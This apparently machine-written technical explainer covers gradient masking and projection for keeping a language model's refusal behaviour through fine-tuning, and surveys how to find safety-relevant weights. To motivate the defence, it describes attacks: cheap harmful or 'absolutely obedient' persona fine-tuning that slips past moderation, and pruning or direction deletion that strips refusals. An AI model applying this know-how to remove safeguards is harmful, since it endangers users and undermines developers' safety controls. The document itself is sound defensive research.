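# Masking and projecting gradients to protect safety behaviour during fine-tuning

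## What the method is for and the ideas it rests on

Gradient masking and gradient projection are two techniques for training a language model on a new task while preserving a behaviour it already has, in this case refusal. Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with things like malware and fraud, and later training on an unrelated task often weakens that behaviour. At each training step, both techniques remove the part of the weight change that would disturb refusal and apply the rest.

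A *base model* has learned to predict text but has had no instruction or safety training. Developers turn it into an *aligned model* by training it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning* here means any later training by a developer or customer. *Benign fine-tuning* uses data with no harmful content, such as maths problems. *Contaminated data* are mostly harmless but include a small share of harmful examples.

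### How fine-tuning moves the weights

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Write the whole list of them as $\theta$. Fine-tuning data consist of prompts $x_i$ paired with the answers $y_i$ that the trainer wants, and the training program measures error with a loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss is low when the model gives the wanted answers high probability. Its gradient $g$ gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. The program moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It repeats this for each small batch of examples.

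That formula has no term for refusal. If the data contain no harmful prompts, the loss is the same whether or not the model would refuse one, so nothing in the loss prevents a useful step from changing weights that refusal depends on.

The model's weights $\theta$ can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per weight. A direction in this space specifies the proportions in which the weights change, and nearly every direction except the axes themselves changes many weights at once. Subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's gives a direction called the *alignment difference*, which is the total change that instruction and safety training produced.

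Many trainers use a *LoRA adapter* instead of updating the full weights. The adapter is a trainable product of two thin matrices, added to a fixed weight matrix. The layer computes with $W + BA$, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 32 (the width of the thin matrices), this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Although $W$ stays the same, the model's behaviour comes from the sum, which changes during training.

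### How much safety benign fine-tuning costs

Two measures recur in this literature. The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful test prompts that the model declines to answer. The *attack success rate* is the share that get a harmful answer:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}[\text{a judge marks the answer to } x \text{ as harmful}]$$

Here $H$ is the set of test prompts, and the judge is usually another language model. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a damaged model can ramble or give a harmless answer instead of refusing. For example, in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), freezing part of a model during a harmful fine-tune reduced unsafe answers, but refusals stayed below their original level on every model tested.

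Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode refusal, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), a later study of speech models, credits them with this. Qi, Zeng and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and counted the share that received a 5. Fine-tuning for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised that share from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used the officially recommended settings for the Llama model. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety further.

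The same thing happens in newer models, sometimes much more strongly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. Attack success rose from 6.2% to 75.4% after only 25 gradient steps (five passes in batches of 20). I would not treat that figure as typical, because their learning rate was two and a half times the one in the 2023 Llama experiment and the training damaged more than refusal. In the same run, the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%.

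Their LoRA experiments are closer to ordinary practice. With a rank-32 adapter, attack success was 2.4% after 100 examples, below where it started, but 44.8% after 5,000. MMLU had slipped only to 65.3% by then, so a customer checking whether the model still worked would have noticed little. The same recipe raised attack success on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 7.3% to 9.1%, so the damage varies a good deal between models. All these figures are averages of just two runs.

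It also varies with the task. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 20 passes over school maths problems and found that attack success rose from 1.5% to 14.5%. Twenty passes over database queries raised it to 45.0%. Guo and colleagues report a starting figure of 6.2% for the same model. Both teams drew their prompts from the 2023 test set (now known as HEx-PHI) but used different judges, so before-and-after comparisons within a paper are safer than comparisons between papers. Every model in these measurements except GPT-3.5 Turbo is open and has 7 or 8 billion weights.

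### Masking and projection

A *gradient mask* $m$ is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight. The training program multiplies the gradient by it, entry by entry, before taking the step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot g)$$

Weights with a zero in the mask receive no update. All the others learn as usual.

Projection does the same for directions that mix many weights. Suppose the trainer has picked $k$ directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Everything reachable by combining them is the *protected subspace*. Projection splits the gradient into the part inside that subspace and the part at right angles to it, and the program keeps only the latter:

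$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(I - P)\,g, \qquad P = \sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j u_j^{\top}$$

If a model has three weights and the gradient is $(3, 1, 2)$, a mask that protects the first weight leaves $(0, 1, 2)$. If refusal instead depends on the sum of the first two weights, the protected direction is $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The part of the gradient along this direction is $(2, 2, 0)$, and subtracting it leaves $(1, -1, 2)$. The first two weights still move, but by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum doesn't change.

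A mask is the special case in which every protected direction is a coordinate axis. $P$ then becomes a diagonal matrix with a one for each frozen weight and a zero elsewhere, and $(I - P)g$ equals $m \odot g$. Anything that can go wrong with a projection can therefore go wrong with a mask. Masks are also more restrictive if refusal depends on combinations of weights, because they have to freeze every weight involved, which blocks changes the new task could have used. But a mask needs only one bit of storage per weight, whereas $k$ general directions need $k$ numbers per weight.

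With plain gradient descent, projecting the gradient at every step keeps each update at right angles to the protected subspace, so the total change to the weights is also at right angles to it, however long training lasts. Adam and similar optimisers rescale the update for each weight separately, which can reintroduce movement within the subspace unless the trainer projects the finished update. Even when projection prevents all such movement, it protects only the subspace that the trainer chose, so the model may still lose its refusal behaviour.

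The phrase "gradient masking" has two other meanings. One comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong output. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the gradient with respect to the input, and a defence "masks" this gradient when it flattens or scrambles it. Researchers in that field mostly use the phrase as a criticism, because the misleading inputs still exist even though the attack fails to find them.

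The other meaning comes from Anthropic and its fellows programme. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe selective gradient masking, a refinement of the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). It confines unwanted knowledge to removable weights while a model is first learning from text. The developer reserves a small set of weights, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$; in one small test model this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units. When a training example is labelled "unwanted", the program zeroes the gradient for all the other weights, so the example changes only the reserved ones. After training, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero. Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove much of the biology knowledge from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. Bringing its performance back to that of an ordinary model took 92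 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. The arithmetic is the same as in the mask above, but the purpose is to delete knowledge, and the mask changes with the label of each example.

### Why protecting a few directions might be enough

The case for both techniques rests on a calculation that Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, set out before arguing that it misleads. It uses the *Fisher information*, a matrix measuring how strongly the model's output probabilities react to small weight changes in each direction:

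$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\top}\right]$$

The average runs over safety-relevant prompts $x$ and the model's own answers $y$. Assume that the aligned model already does as well as it can on these prompts. Then a small change cannot improve matters, the first-order effect vanishes, and for a weight change $\Delta\theta$ the loss in safety is roughly

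$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j\,(u_j \cdot \Delta\theta)^2$$

where the $u_j$ are the eigenvectors of $F$ and the $\lambda_j$ their eigenvalues. Each $\lambda_j$ is the *curvature* along its direction, meaning how fast the gradient of this safety loss changes as the weights move that way. If a handful of the $\lambda_j$ are large and the rest close to zero, movement along that handful does nearly all the harm.

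The measurements above show that benign fine-tuning often affects refusal. This would hardly ever happen if fine-tuning gradients were random, because a random direction in a space of $n$ dimensions has only about $d/n$ of its squared length inside any fixed subspace of $d$ dimensions. For 100 directions in a model with 8 billion weights, that is one part in 80 million. Zhang and colleagues report that gradients for ordinary tasks often point partly against those for safety, and they use projection to keep the two separate.

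That remedy needs three things to be true.

- **Concentration.** Refusal depends on few weights or directions, and the trainer can find them. Guo and colleagues offer some support: in the late layers and elsewhere, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the top 64 for safety prompts, against 27% for science questions. If concentration fails, refusal can break through directions that nobody protected.
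- **Separation.** The model can learn the new task from the directions that remain. If it cannot, the trainer keeps refusal at the price of a worse result on the task.
- **Stability.** The directions that mattered before fine-tuning still matter after thousands of steps. If they shift, the projection goes on protecting a subspace that has lost its importance.

Concentration is the easiest of these to measure, since a researcher can do it on the aligned model before any fine-tuning. Stability is the hardest, because it can be observed only as training proceeds. It is also the one that Springer and colleagues dispute. They argue that the curvature of the task's loss turns training towards sensitive directions even when the first steps avoid them.

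### Who runs the training code

A mask binds only those who run it, so its value depends on who wants the safeguards kept and who controls the training program.

When the data is harmless, a company may fine-tune an open model on its own machines or upload its data to a provider that runs the training. In both cases, whoever controls the training code has a reason to switch the mask on, because neither the company nor the provider wants the model to lose its safety behaviour. The remaining objections are the mask's cost and its effect on task performance.

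Harmful exchanges can also enter the training data by accident, unnoticed in a company's support logs or scraped text. The company still controls the training and wants a model that refuses, but the technical problem is harder than with harmless data, which damages refusal only as a side effect of learning something else. Harmful examples train the model directly to comply, so training will increase compliance through any weight changes the method leaves open.

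An attacker who wants to remove a model's safeguards does not always control the training code. In a hosted service, the customer uploads data and the provider does the training, so the provider's mask stays in place and the attacker can only try to overcome it through the data. Qi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume this arrangement. Without a mask, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20 and raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. Another ten examples contained nothing toxic but taught the model to adopt an "absolutely obedient" persona. They raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. Screening the data would have missed that attack, which is a fair argument for having some defence in the training step itself.

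No scheme of this kind protects against someone who downloads an open model, because they run their own code and can delete the line that applies the mask. Attackers who must leave the mask in place can still adapt to it. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, freezing 18 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B failed to preserve refusal against harmful training of the rest.

Gradient masking and projection would be best suited to a hosted fine-tuning service, but they are not described in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* or Google Cloud's Gemini tuning documentation. OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks it from deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft's preview, written for the GPT-4o generation, also includes checking the training data before fine-tuning. These checks are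 among the usual defences listed in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025): filtering the data, evaluating the tuned model and moderating it in use. OpenAI is also ending self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, it closed fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers from 6 January 2027.

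## Choosing which weights or directions to protect

A mask or projection protects only the weights or directions that the trainer chooses, so the trainer must first find the ones that support safety behaviour. The usual method uses the aligned model and some harmful prompts to estimate how much refusal depends on each part of the model, which can be a single weight, a neuron, a whole layer or a direction that combines many weights.

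### Scoring single weights

The finest-grained scores come from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a network smaller. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, adapted two of them to refusal. SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient on harmful prompts paired with refusals:

$$I(W) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\left|\,W \odot \nabla_W L(x)\,\right|$$

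Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes it by $-w$, so $w$ times its gradient is a first-order estimate of the effect on the loss. Taking the absolute value before averaging stops opposite effects in different examples from cancelling. Wanda is cheaper because it needs no gradient. It multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the input $X_j$ that reaches it, measured over the words of the refusals:

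$$I_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Choosing weights only by how highly they score for refusal selects the wrong ones. A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, so many weights that matter for refusal also matter for everything else. When Wei and colleagues deleted the top-scoring weights from Llama-2-7B-chat, refusals disappeared and average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score roughly 0.375, since three of the tests offer two choices and three offer about four.

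Their remedy was to compute the same score on ordinary instructions and subtract one set from the other:

$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{safety}}(q) \setminus S^{\text{utility}}(p)$$

Here $S^{\text{safety}}(q)$ contains the top $q$% of weights in each matrix row by safety score, and $S^{\text{utility}}(p)$ contains the top $p$% by score on everyday instructions. With $p$ and $q$ chosen by grid search, deleting less than 3% of the weights removed nearly all refusals while accuracy stayed above 0.5. This held for plain prompts, prompts with an optimised string of characters added, and altered sampling settings. The 13-billion-weight Llama-2 model behaved similarly.

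This is the best-known evidence that safety is concentrated, but it is a little weaker than it seems. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked a stock refusal phrase, so the result shows that the model stopped refusing, but not necessarily that it gave useful harmful answers. An accuracy just above 0.5 could also mean that the model had lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

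Pruning also differs from protection because fine-tuning rarely sets a weight to zero. It moves the weight by some small amount $\delta$, and the first-order effect is $\delta$ times the gradient, whatever the size of $w$. SNIP ranks a large weight above a small one with the same gradient, which makes sense for deletion but has no obvious justification for choosing what to freeze.

### Finding neurons

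A *neuron* in this work usually means a whole row or column of a weight matrix. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, looked for neurons whose removal noticeably changes the model's internal state on every harmful query in a set $X$:

$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{safe}} = \left\{N : \lVert h_{\setminus N}(x) - h(x)\rVert_2 \ge \epsilon \ \text{ for all } x \in X\right\}$$

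Here $h(x)$ is a layer's output and $h_{\setminus N}(x)$ is the same output with neuron $N$ set to zero. Testing neurons one by one would take far too long, so Zhao and colleagues compute the scores in parallel. In each layer's *feed-forward* part, which processes each word separately, the effect of removing a neuron is its activation times its outgoing weights, so one pass through the model gives all the feed-forward scores. For the *attention* part, which moves information between words, they use an approximation.

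Their method, SN-Tune, uses this search to choose which neurons to train for better safety, but a trainer could also use it to choose which ones to freeze. The search involves no harmless prompts, so it could also select neurons that matter for every prompt. The deletion results suggest that the search does not mainly select such neurons. Setting about 0.5% of neurons to zero raised average attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 4.2% to 87.2%, compared with 6.0% for the same number of random neurons. Average accuracy on general knowledge and maths fell only from 36.5% to 34.8%. A variant, RSN-Tune, runs the same search on Wikipedia text and drops any neuron that appears in both sets. It gave only partial protection during later maths training, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a shortage of non-overlapping neurons.

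Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNeuron*, put the contrast with harmless prompts into the score itself. For each feed-forward neuron $j$, they compare its mean activation on the two kinds of prompt:

$$d_j = \frac{\bar{a}_j^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_j^{\,\text{harmless}}}{s_j}$$

The pooled standard deviation $s_j$ puts neurons with high and low variance on the same scale. Wang and colleagues also select neurons whose raw increase $\bar{a}_j^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_j^{\,\text{harmless}}$ is unusually large for their layer. The method needs two lists of prompts but no answers or gradients. Deleting the selected neurons from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised the number of harmful answers to 313 jailbreak prompts from 14 to 279.

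The deletion test matters because a neuron can respond to harmful prompts without contributing to refusal. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of each attention head in Llama-2-7B-chat. For more than half of the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet for the same loss of general ability, deleting the heads with the most accurate classifiers weakened refusal less than deleting weights chosen by set difference. Information about harm is widespread in the model, so its presence is a poor guide to where refusal comes from.

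The two neuron searches also find safety neurons in different places. Zhao and colleagues find 77% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety neurons in attention, and deleting those in the first ten layers was nearly enough to destroy refusal. Wang and colleagues find theirs mostly in the middle and late layers of the Qwen2.5 models. The difference is partly due to how they define safety neurons, since Wang and colleagues don't search attention. Still, a mask built from one search would leave many of the neurons found by the other unprotected.

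### Scanning for a band of layers

The coarsest approach protects whole layers. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, put every prompt into the same template, so that the final word is always the same and its vector starts out identical. They then measured how far the vectors drift apart. If $v_n^k$ and $v_{n'}^k$ are the layer-$k$ vectors for two harmless prompts, and $v_m^k$ is the one for a harmful prompt, the gap at layer $k$ is

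$$\text{gap}_k = \text{avg}\left[\angle(v_n^k, v_m^k) - \angle(v_n^k, v_{n'}^k)\right]$$

Subtracting the angle between two harmless prompts removes the effect of prompts having different topics. With 100 prompts of each kind and 500 random pairings, the gap was close to zero in the first few layers of four aligned models, widened quickly in the middle layers, and then levelled off. The three available base models showed no noticeable gap at any layer, which suggests that alignment training created the gap.

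The angle curve gives only a rough range of layers, so Li, Yao and colleagues refine it by multiplying all the weights in a candidate band by a constant and observing how behaviour changes. Scaling layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2 cut the number of malicious queries that the model tended to answer from 29 to 9. Such counts barely change when the band's edges shift slightly, so the final search counts wrongly refused harmless prompts, which is a more sensitive measure.

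Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, applied the procedure to the same four models and could not identify a band in any of them. Such a band may still exist, but this result is a good reason to rerun the scan before relying on published layer numbers.

### Directions in the safety gradient

All the methods so far produce a mask. A projection needs directions instead, and the most direct source is the gradient of the loss on a refusal. *Singular value decomposition* splits the gradient $G$ of a weight matrix into simple pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

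$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{energy}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

Each piece pairs a direction $v_i$ in the layer's input with a direction $u_i$ in its output. The energy is the share of the gradient's squared size that the first $k$ pieces account for.

Zhang and colleagues found that ten directions held 85% of the safety gradient's energy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 45% for maths and 35% for database queries. The safety figures were 88% for Mistral-7B and 90% for Qwen2.5-7B, and neither maths nor database queries exceeded 48% on any of the three models. The gap shrinks as the number of directions grows. With 100 directions, Llama's figures were 96% for safety and 77% for maths.

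"Ten directions" means ten for each weight matrix, and Zhang and colleagues protect the output directions $u_i$. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, blocking every change to the output along one $u_i$ blocks 4,096 dimensions of weight change, one for each entry in a row. Ten output directions span 40,960 dimensions, about 0.24% of the weight space. Storing them takes 40,960 numbers, far fewer than ten unrestricted directions in weight space would need.

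Zhang and colleagues also compared the directions from a single safety example with those from a full batch, using the overlap

$$\phi = \frac{\lVert U_{\text{single}}^{\top} U_{\text{batch}} \rVert_F^2}{\min(\text{rank}\,U_{\text{single}},\ \text{rank}\,U_{\text{batch}})}$$

The columns of each $U$ are the output directions, and $\phi$ is 1 when one set lies entirely within the span of the other and 0 when the two are at right angles. In Llama, $\phi$ stayed above 0.8, compared with about 0.002 for two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space. Finding the directions again during training therefore takes little compute, and Zhang and colleagues do this in the projection method SPF.

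Both results may arise partly because refusals are short and similar to one another, while worked maths solutions are long and varied. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one term for each word position, so its rank cannot exceed the number of positions. Short, repetitive text would tend to produce a concentrated gradient, and the gradient from one example would tend to resemble that of the batch, even if refusal depended on weights throughout the model. Comparing refusals with harmless answers that are equally short and uniform would help separate the effect of refusal from that of text length and repetition.

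### Directions in the layer inputs

Another option is to keep each layer's output the same on harmful prompts. If fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix, the output for an input $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$. The trainer can therefore collect the inputs that reach the layer on harmful prompts as the columns of a matrix $X$, take its $k$ strongest singular vectors $U_k$, and remove the part of the update that acts on them:

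$$\Delta W \leftarrow \Delta W\,(I - U_k U_k^{\top})$$

Any input within the span of $U_k$ now produces the same output as before. If every layer is protected this way and the spans cover all the layers' inputs on those prompts, the computation on them stays fixed, because each layer passes unchanged values to the next. With a smaller $k$, the remaining errors can add up across layers.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, give some reason to look at a layer's inputs. They studied small models trained on synthetic data and, where possible, Llama models. They found that safety training slightly changes the feed-forward weights, pushing unsafe inputs towards the weights' *null space*, the set of inputs that a matrix maps to zero. An analysis of the layer's outputs would show little along these directions, but an analysis of its inputs would still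 reveal them.

The closest tested method, Wei and colleagues' ActSVD, uses outputs rather than inputs. It takes the strongest singular vectors of $WX$, computed over the words of the refusals, and treats the part of $W$ that produces them as safety-relevant. Deleting only the strongest direction cut average accuracy to 0.38, about the level of guessing, so the model needs that direction for much more than refusals. Directions taken from inputs would probably have the same problem, because harmful prompts are still ordinary English. Protecting all these directions would leave the model less room to learn the new task.

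Wei and colleagues got a much cleaner result by removing the overlap with ordinary tasks:

$$\Delta W = (I - \Pi^{u})\,\Pi^{s}\, W$$

Here $\Pi^s$ projects onto the main output directions for refusals and $\Pi^u$ onto those for ordinary instructions. Deleting six safety directions in this way, while leaving the top 96 ordinary directions alone, removed refusals on 71% of plain harmful prompts and kept accuracy at 0.58. This is better evidence that refusal can be separated from general ability than the 3% pruning result is.

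### Directions of high curvature

The safety gradient has a basic weakness as a guide to which directions to protect, because it would average to zero if the aligned model already gave exactly the wanted refusals. The singular vectors would then reflect only noise. In practice the gradient isn't zero, partly because the wanted refusal may differ from what the model would say. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use the same fixed refusal for all three of their models.

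The Fisher information avoids this problem because it averages products of gradients, which do not cancel. The protected subspace is the span of the Fisher matrix's leading eigenvectors. The obstacle is the matrix's size, which is about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries for a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix.

Springer and colleagues therefore treat each weight matrix separately and compress its gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection. Using 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, they found that the eigenvalues fell off steeply in every layer. Guo and colleagues' eigenvalue measurement is consistent with this.

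Some of that steepness is automatic, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. At least 3,996 of the 4,096 would be zero in any model, so only the decay within the first 100 is informative. The calculation also uses answers from a dataset, whereas the definition requires the model's own answers. Its eigenvectors belong to the compressed space, so a trainer would have to map them back to the weights before protecting anything.

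Springer and colleagues tested whether these directions matter by computing a score, $\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$, where $F$ is the original Fisher matrix and $\Delta\theta$ is the weight change from fine-tuning. They used seven fine-tuning datasets and models with 1.7 and 3 billion weights. When they trained all the weights, the score was generally higher for datasets that made the models more harmful, but it did not single out a set of Alpaca examples chosen for their effect on safety. When they trained LoRA adapters, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. They suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix does not capture. This is a serious limitation because many trainers use adapters.

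### Whether a second search finds the same set

If refusal has a definite location, searches with different harmful prompts should find the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues ran each method on ten datasets and divided the number of items in all ten selections by the number in at least one:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}$$

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the result was 0.29 to 0.42 for SNIP, 0.57 to 0.72 for Wanda, and 0.62 for Zhao and colleagues' neurons. A method for finding safety weights inside LoRA adapters scored 0.01 on Mistral-7B. Li, Su and colleagues conclude that a well-defined safety region may not exist, or that current methods cannot reliably find it.

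The numbers are low partly because the test requires all ten searches to agree. If each search independently had a 90% chance of finding any given weight in a fixed pool of safety weights, all ten would agree on only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the pool. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common. A SNIP score of 0.29 is therefore compatible with a stable core and an uncertain boundary. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern across ten categories of harm in Llama-3-8B. The share of common neurons fell as they added categories, then levelled off after six or seven.

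When the weights that ordinary tasks also use were removed, the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16 for Zhao and colleagues' neurons, and to between 0.17 and 0.24 for SNIP. Much of the agreement between searches therefore came from weights that matter for general language. The selection of weights specific to safety, which a trainer could freeze with little harm to the task, depends most on the choice of prompts. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) also disputes the separation of safety directions.

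It would be sensible to run the search on several datasets and freeze every weight that any of the searches finds. This may freeze some weights unnecessarily, but that only makes the model somewhat less able to adapt to the new task, whereas fine-tuning could weaken refusal if a safety weight is missed.

### Why breaking refusal is easier than preserving it

Most of the evidence above comes from deletion experiments, in which researchers remove a part of the model and refusal disappears. This shows that the part is necessary for refusal in the model as it stands. For protection to work, the part must also be sufficient to preserve refusal, whatever changes training makes to the rest of the model. Deletion experiments don't test this because they change only the selected part.

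A network with three weights shows the difference. On a harmful prompt, two routes with strengths $a$ and $b$ feed a shared output weight $g$, and the network refuses if

$$r = g\,(a + b) \ge 1$$

All three weights start at 1, so $r = 2$ and either route is enough by itself.

| Change | $r$ | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete $g$ | 0 | No |
| Delete $a$ only | 1 | Yes |
| Delete $b$ only | 1 | Yes |
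| Freeze $g$; training lowers $a$ and $b$ to 0.4 | 0.8 | No |
| Freeze $g$ and $a$; training lowers $b$ to 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Freeze $g$ and $a$; training lowers $b$ to −0.3 | 0.7 | No |

Deleting weights one at a time identifies $g$ as the only safety weight. A weight-times-gradient score (applied to $r$) also ranks $g$ highest, at 2, with each route at 1. But freezing only $g$ fails, because training can still weaken both routes together. Freezing both $g$ and $a$ works if $b$ only shrinks toward zero, even though $a$ looked dispensable in the deletion test. It stops working once $b$ turns negative and counteracts $a$, which training on harmful answers might cause.

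Real models can also learn to bypass a frozen set of weights. Wang and colleagues froze the safety neurons they had found and trained the remaining weights to prefer safe answers. When they then deleted those neurons, the retrained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave 56 harmful answers out of 313, compared with 255 after the same kind of training without freezing. The benefit was smaller on the 7B model (183 against 245) and negligible on Llama-3.2-3B (20 against 22). But the 14B result shows that weights outside the selected set can learn to produce refusals. They could in principle learn to produce compliance instead, and Wei and colleagues suggest this kind of bypass to explain why freezing safety weights did little to preserve refusal in their fine-tuning tests.

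The table below compares the methods in practice. Sample sizes come from the published experiments. The alignment difference, another source of directions, needs no prompts but requires the base model's weights.

| Method | Data needed | Cost | Granularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight scores with set difference | 128 harmful prompts with refusals, and as many ordinary instructions with answers | SNIP: one gradient per example; Wanda: forward passes only | Single weights |
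| Effect of switching neurons off | About 200 harmful prompts; general text to remove shared neurons | Forward passes with the parallel version; very slow one neuron at a time | Rows or columns of a matrix |
| Activation contrast | Harmful and harmless prompts, without answers | Forward passes only | Feed-forward neurons |
| Layer scan | About 100 prompts for the angle curve, then about 730 to set the boundaries | Cheap first stage; the second generates answers again for each candidate band | Whole layers |
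| Singular vectors of the safety gradient | As little as one harmful prompt with a refusal | One gradient and a small decomposition per matrix, repeated if directions are updated in training | Output directions of each matrix |
| Main directions of layer inputs | Harmful prompts; ordinary prompts to remove shared directions | Forward passes and one decomposition per layer | Input directions of each matrix |
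| Leading Fisher eigenvectors | About 100 safe answers | One gradient per answer, plus heavy storage or lossy compression | Any direction in weight space, usually within one matrix |

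## Masking gradients to freeze weights, neurons or layers

Once the trainer has chosen what to protect, freezing it takes one extra line in the training program, which sets its gradients to zero. A weight with a zero gradient can still change, however, because other parts of the training loop can also alter it.

### The training loop

Most language-model trainers use AdamW, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for each weight. One of them, $a$, follows the recent gradient and is usually called *momentum*. The other, $b$, follows the squared gradient. With a mask $m$, the program repeats four steps for every batch:

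1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the task loss.
2. Multiply it by the mask: $g' = m \odot g$.
3. Update the optimiser's averages: $a \leftarrow \beta_1 a + (1-\beta_1)\,g'$ and $b \leftarrow \beta_2 b + (1-\beta_2)\,g' \odot g'$.
4. Write the new weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{b}+\varepsilon} + \lambda\theta\right)$$

Usual settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term is *weight decay*, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. (AdamW also corrects both averages for having started at zero, which makes no difference here.)

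Many training programs also clip gradients, which means they shrink the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. The mask should come before clipping. Otherwise the gradients of frozen weights count towards the length, and the trainable weights take smaller steps than they should.

### Two ways a masked weight can still move

The first leak is momentum, which can keep moving a masked weight if the trainer switches the mask on partway through, changes it during training, or loads optimiser averages saved from an earlier stage. The masked weight then has a zero gradient but a non-zero $a$, which shrinks by only 10% per step, while $b$ hardly changes. A weight that was moving by the full learning rate at each step will drift by another $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 9$ times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0001 that is 0.0009, or 4.5% of a weight of 0.02. If the mask is on from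 the first step and the optimiser starts fresh, $a$ stays at zero for every masked weight and this leak doesn't occur.

Weight decay is the second leak, and it happens even with a fresh optimiser. The term $\lambda\theta$ doesn't involve the gradient, so the mask never touches it. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, each step multiplies a masked weight by $1 - 0.00001$, and after 1,000 steps

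$$(1 - 0.00001)^{1000} \approx 0.990$$

The "frozen" weight has shrunk by about 1%. After 10,000 steps it would have shrunk by nearly 10%.

When the trainer freezes whole matrices or layers, both leaks are easy to close: leave those matrices out of the optimiser altogether. In PyTorch, the most common training library, setting a gradient to zero does not do this, because the optimiser skips only parameters that have no gradient at all. A mask that picks out single entries needs another solution, since the optimiser handles each matrix as a unit. One option is to multiply the whole finished update, decay included, by the mask. Another is to save the original values $\theta_0$ and copy them back after every step:

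$$\theta \leftarrow m \odot \theta + (1 - m) \odot \theta_0$$

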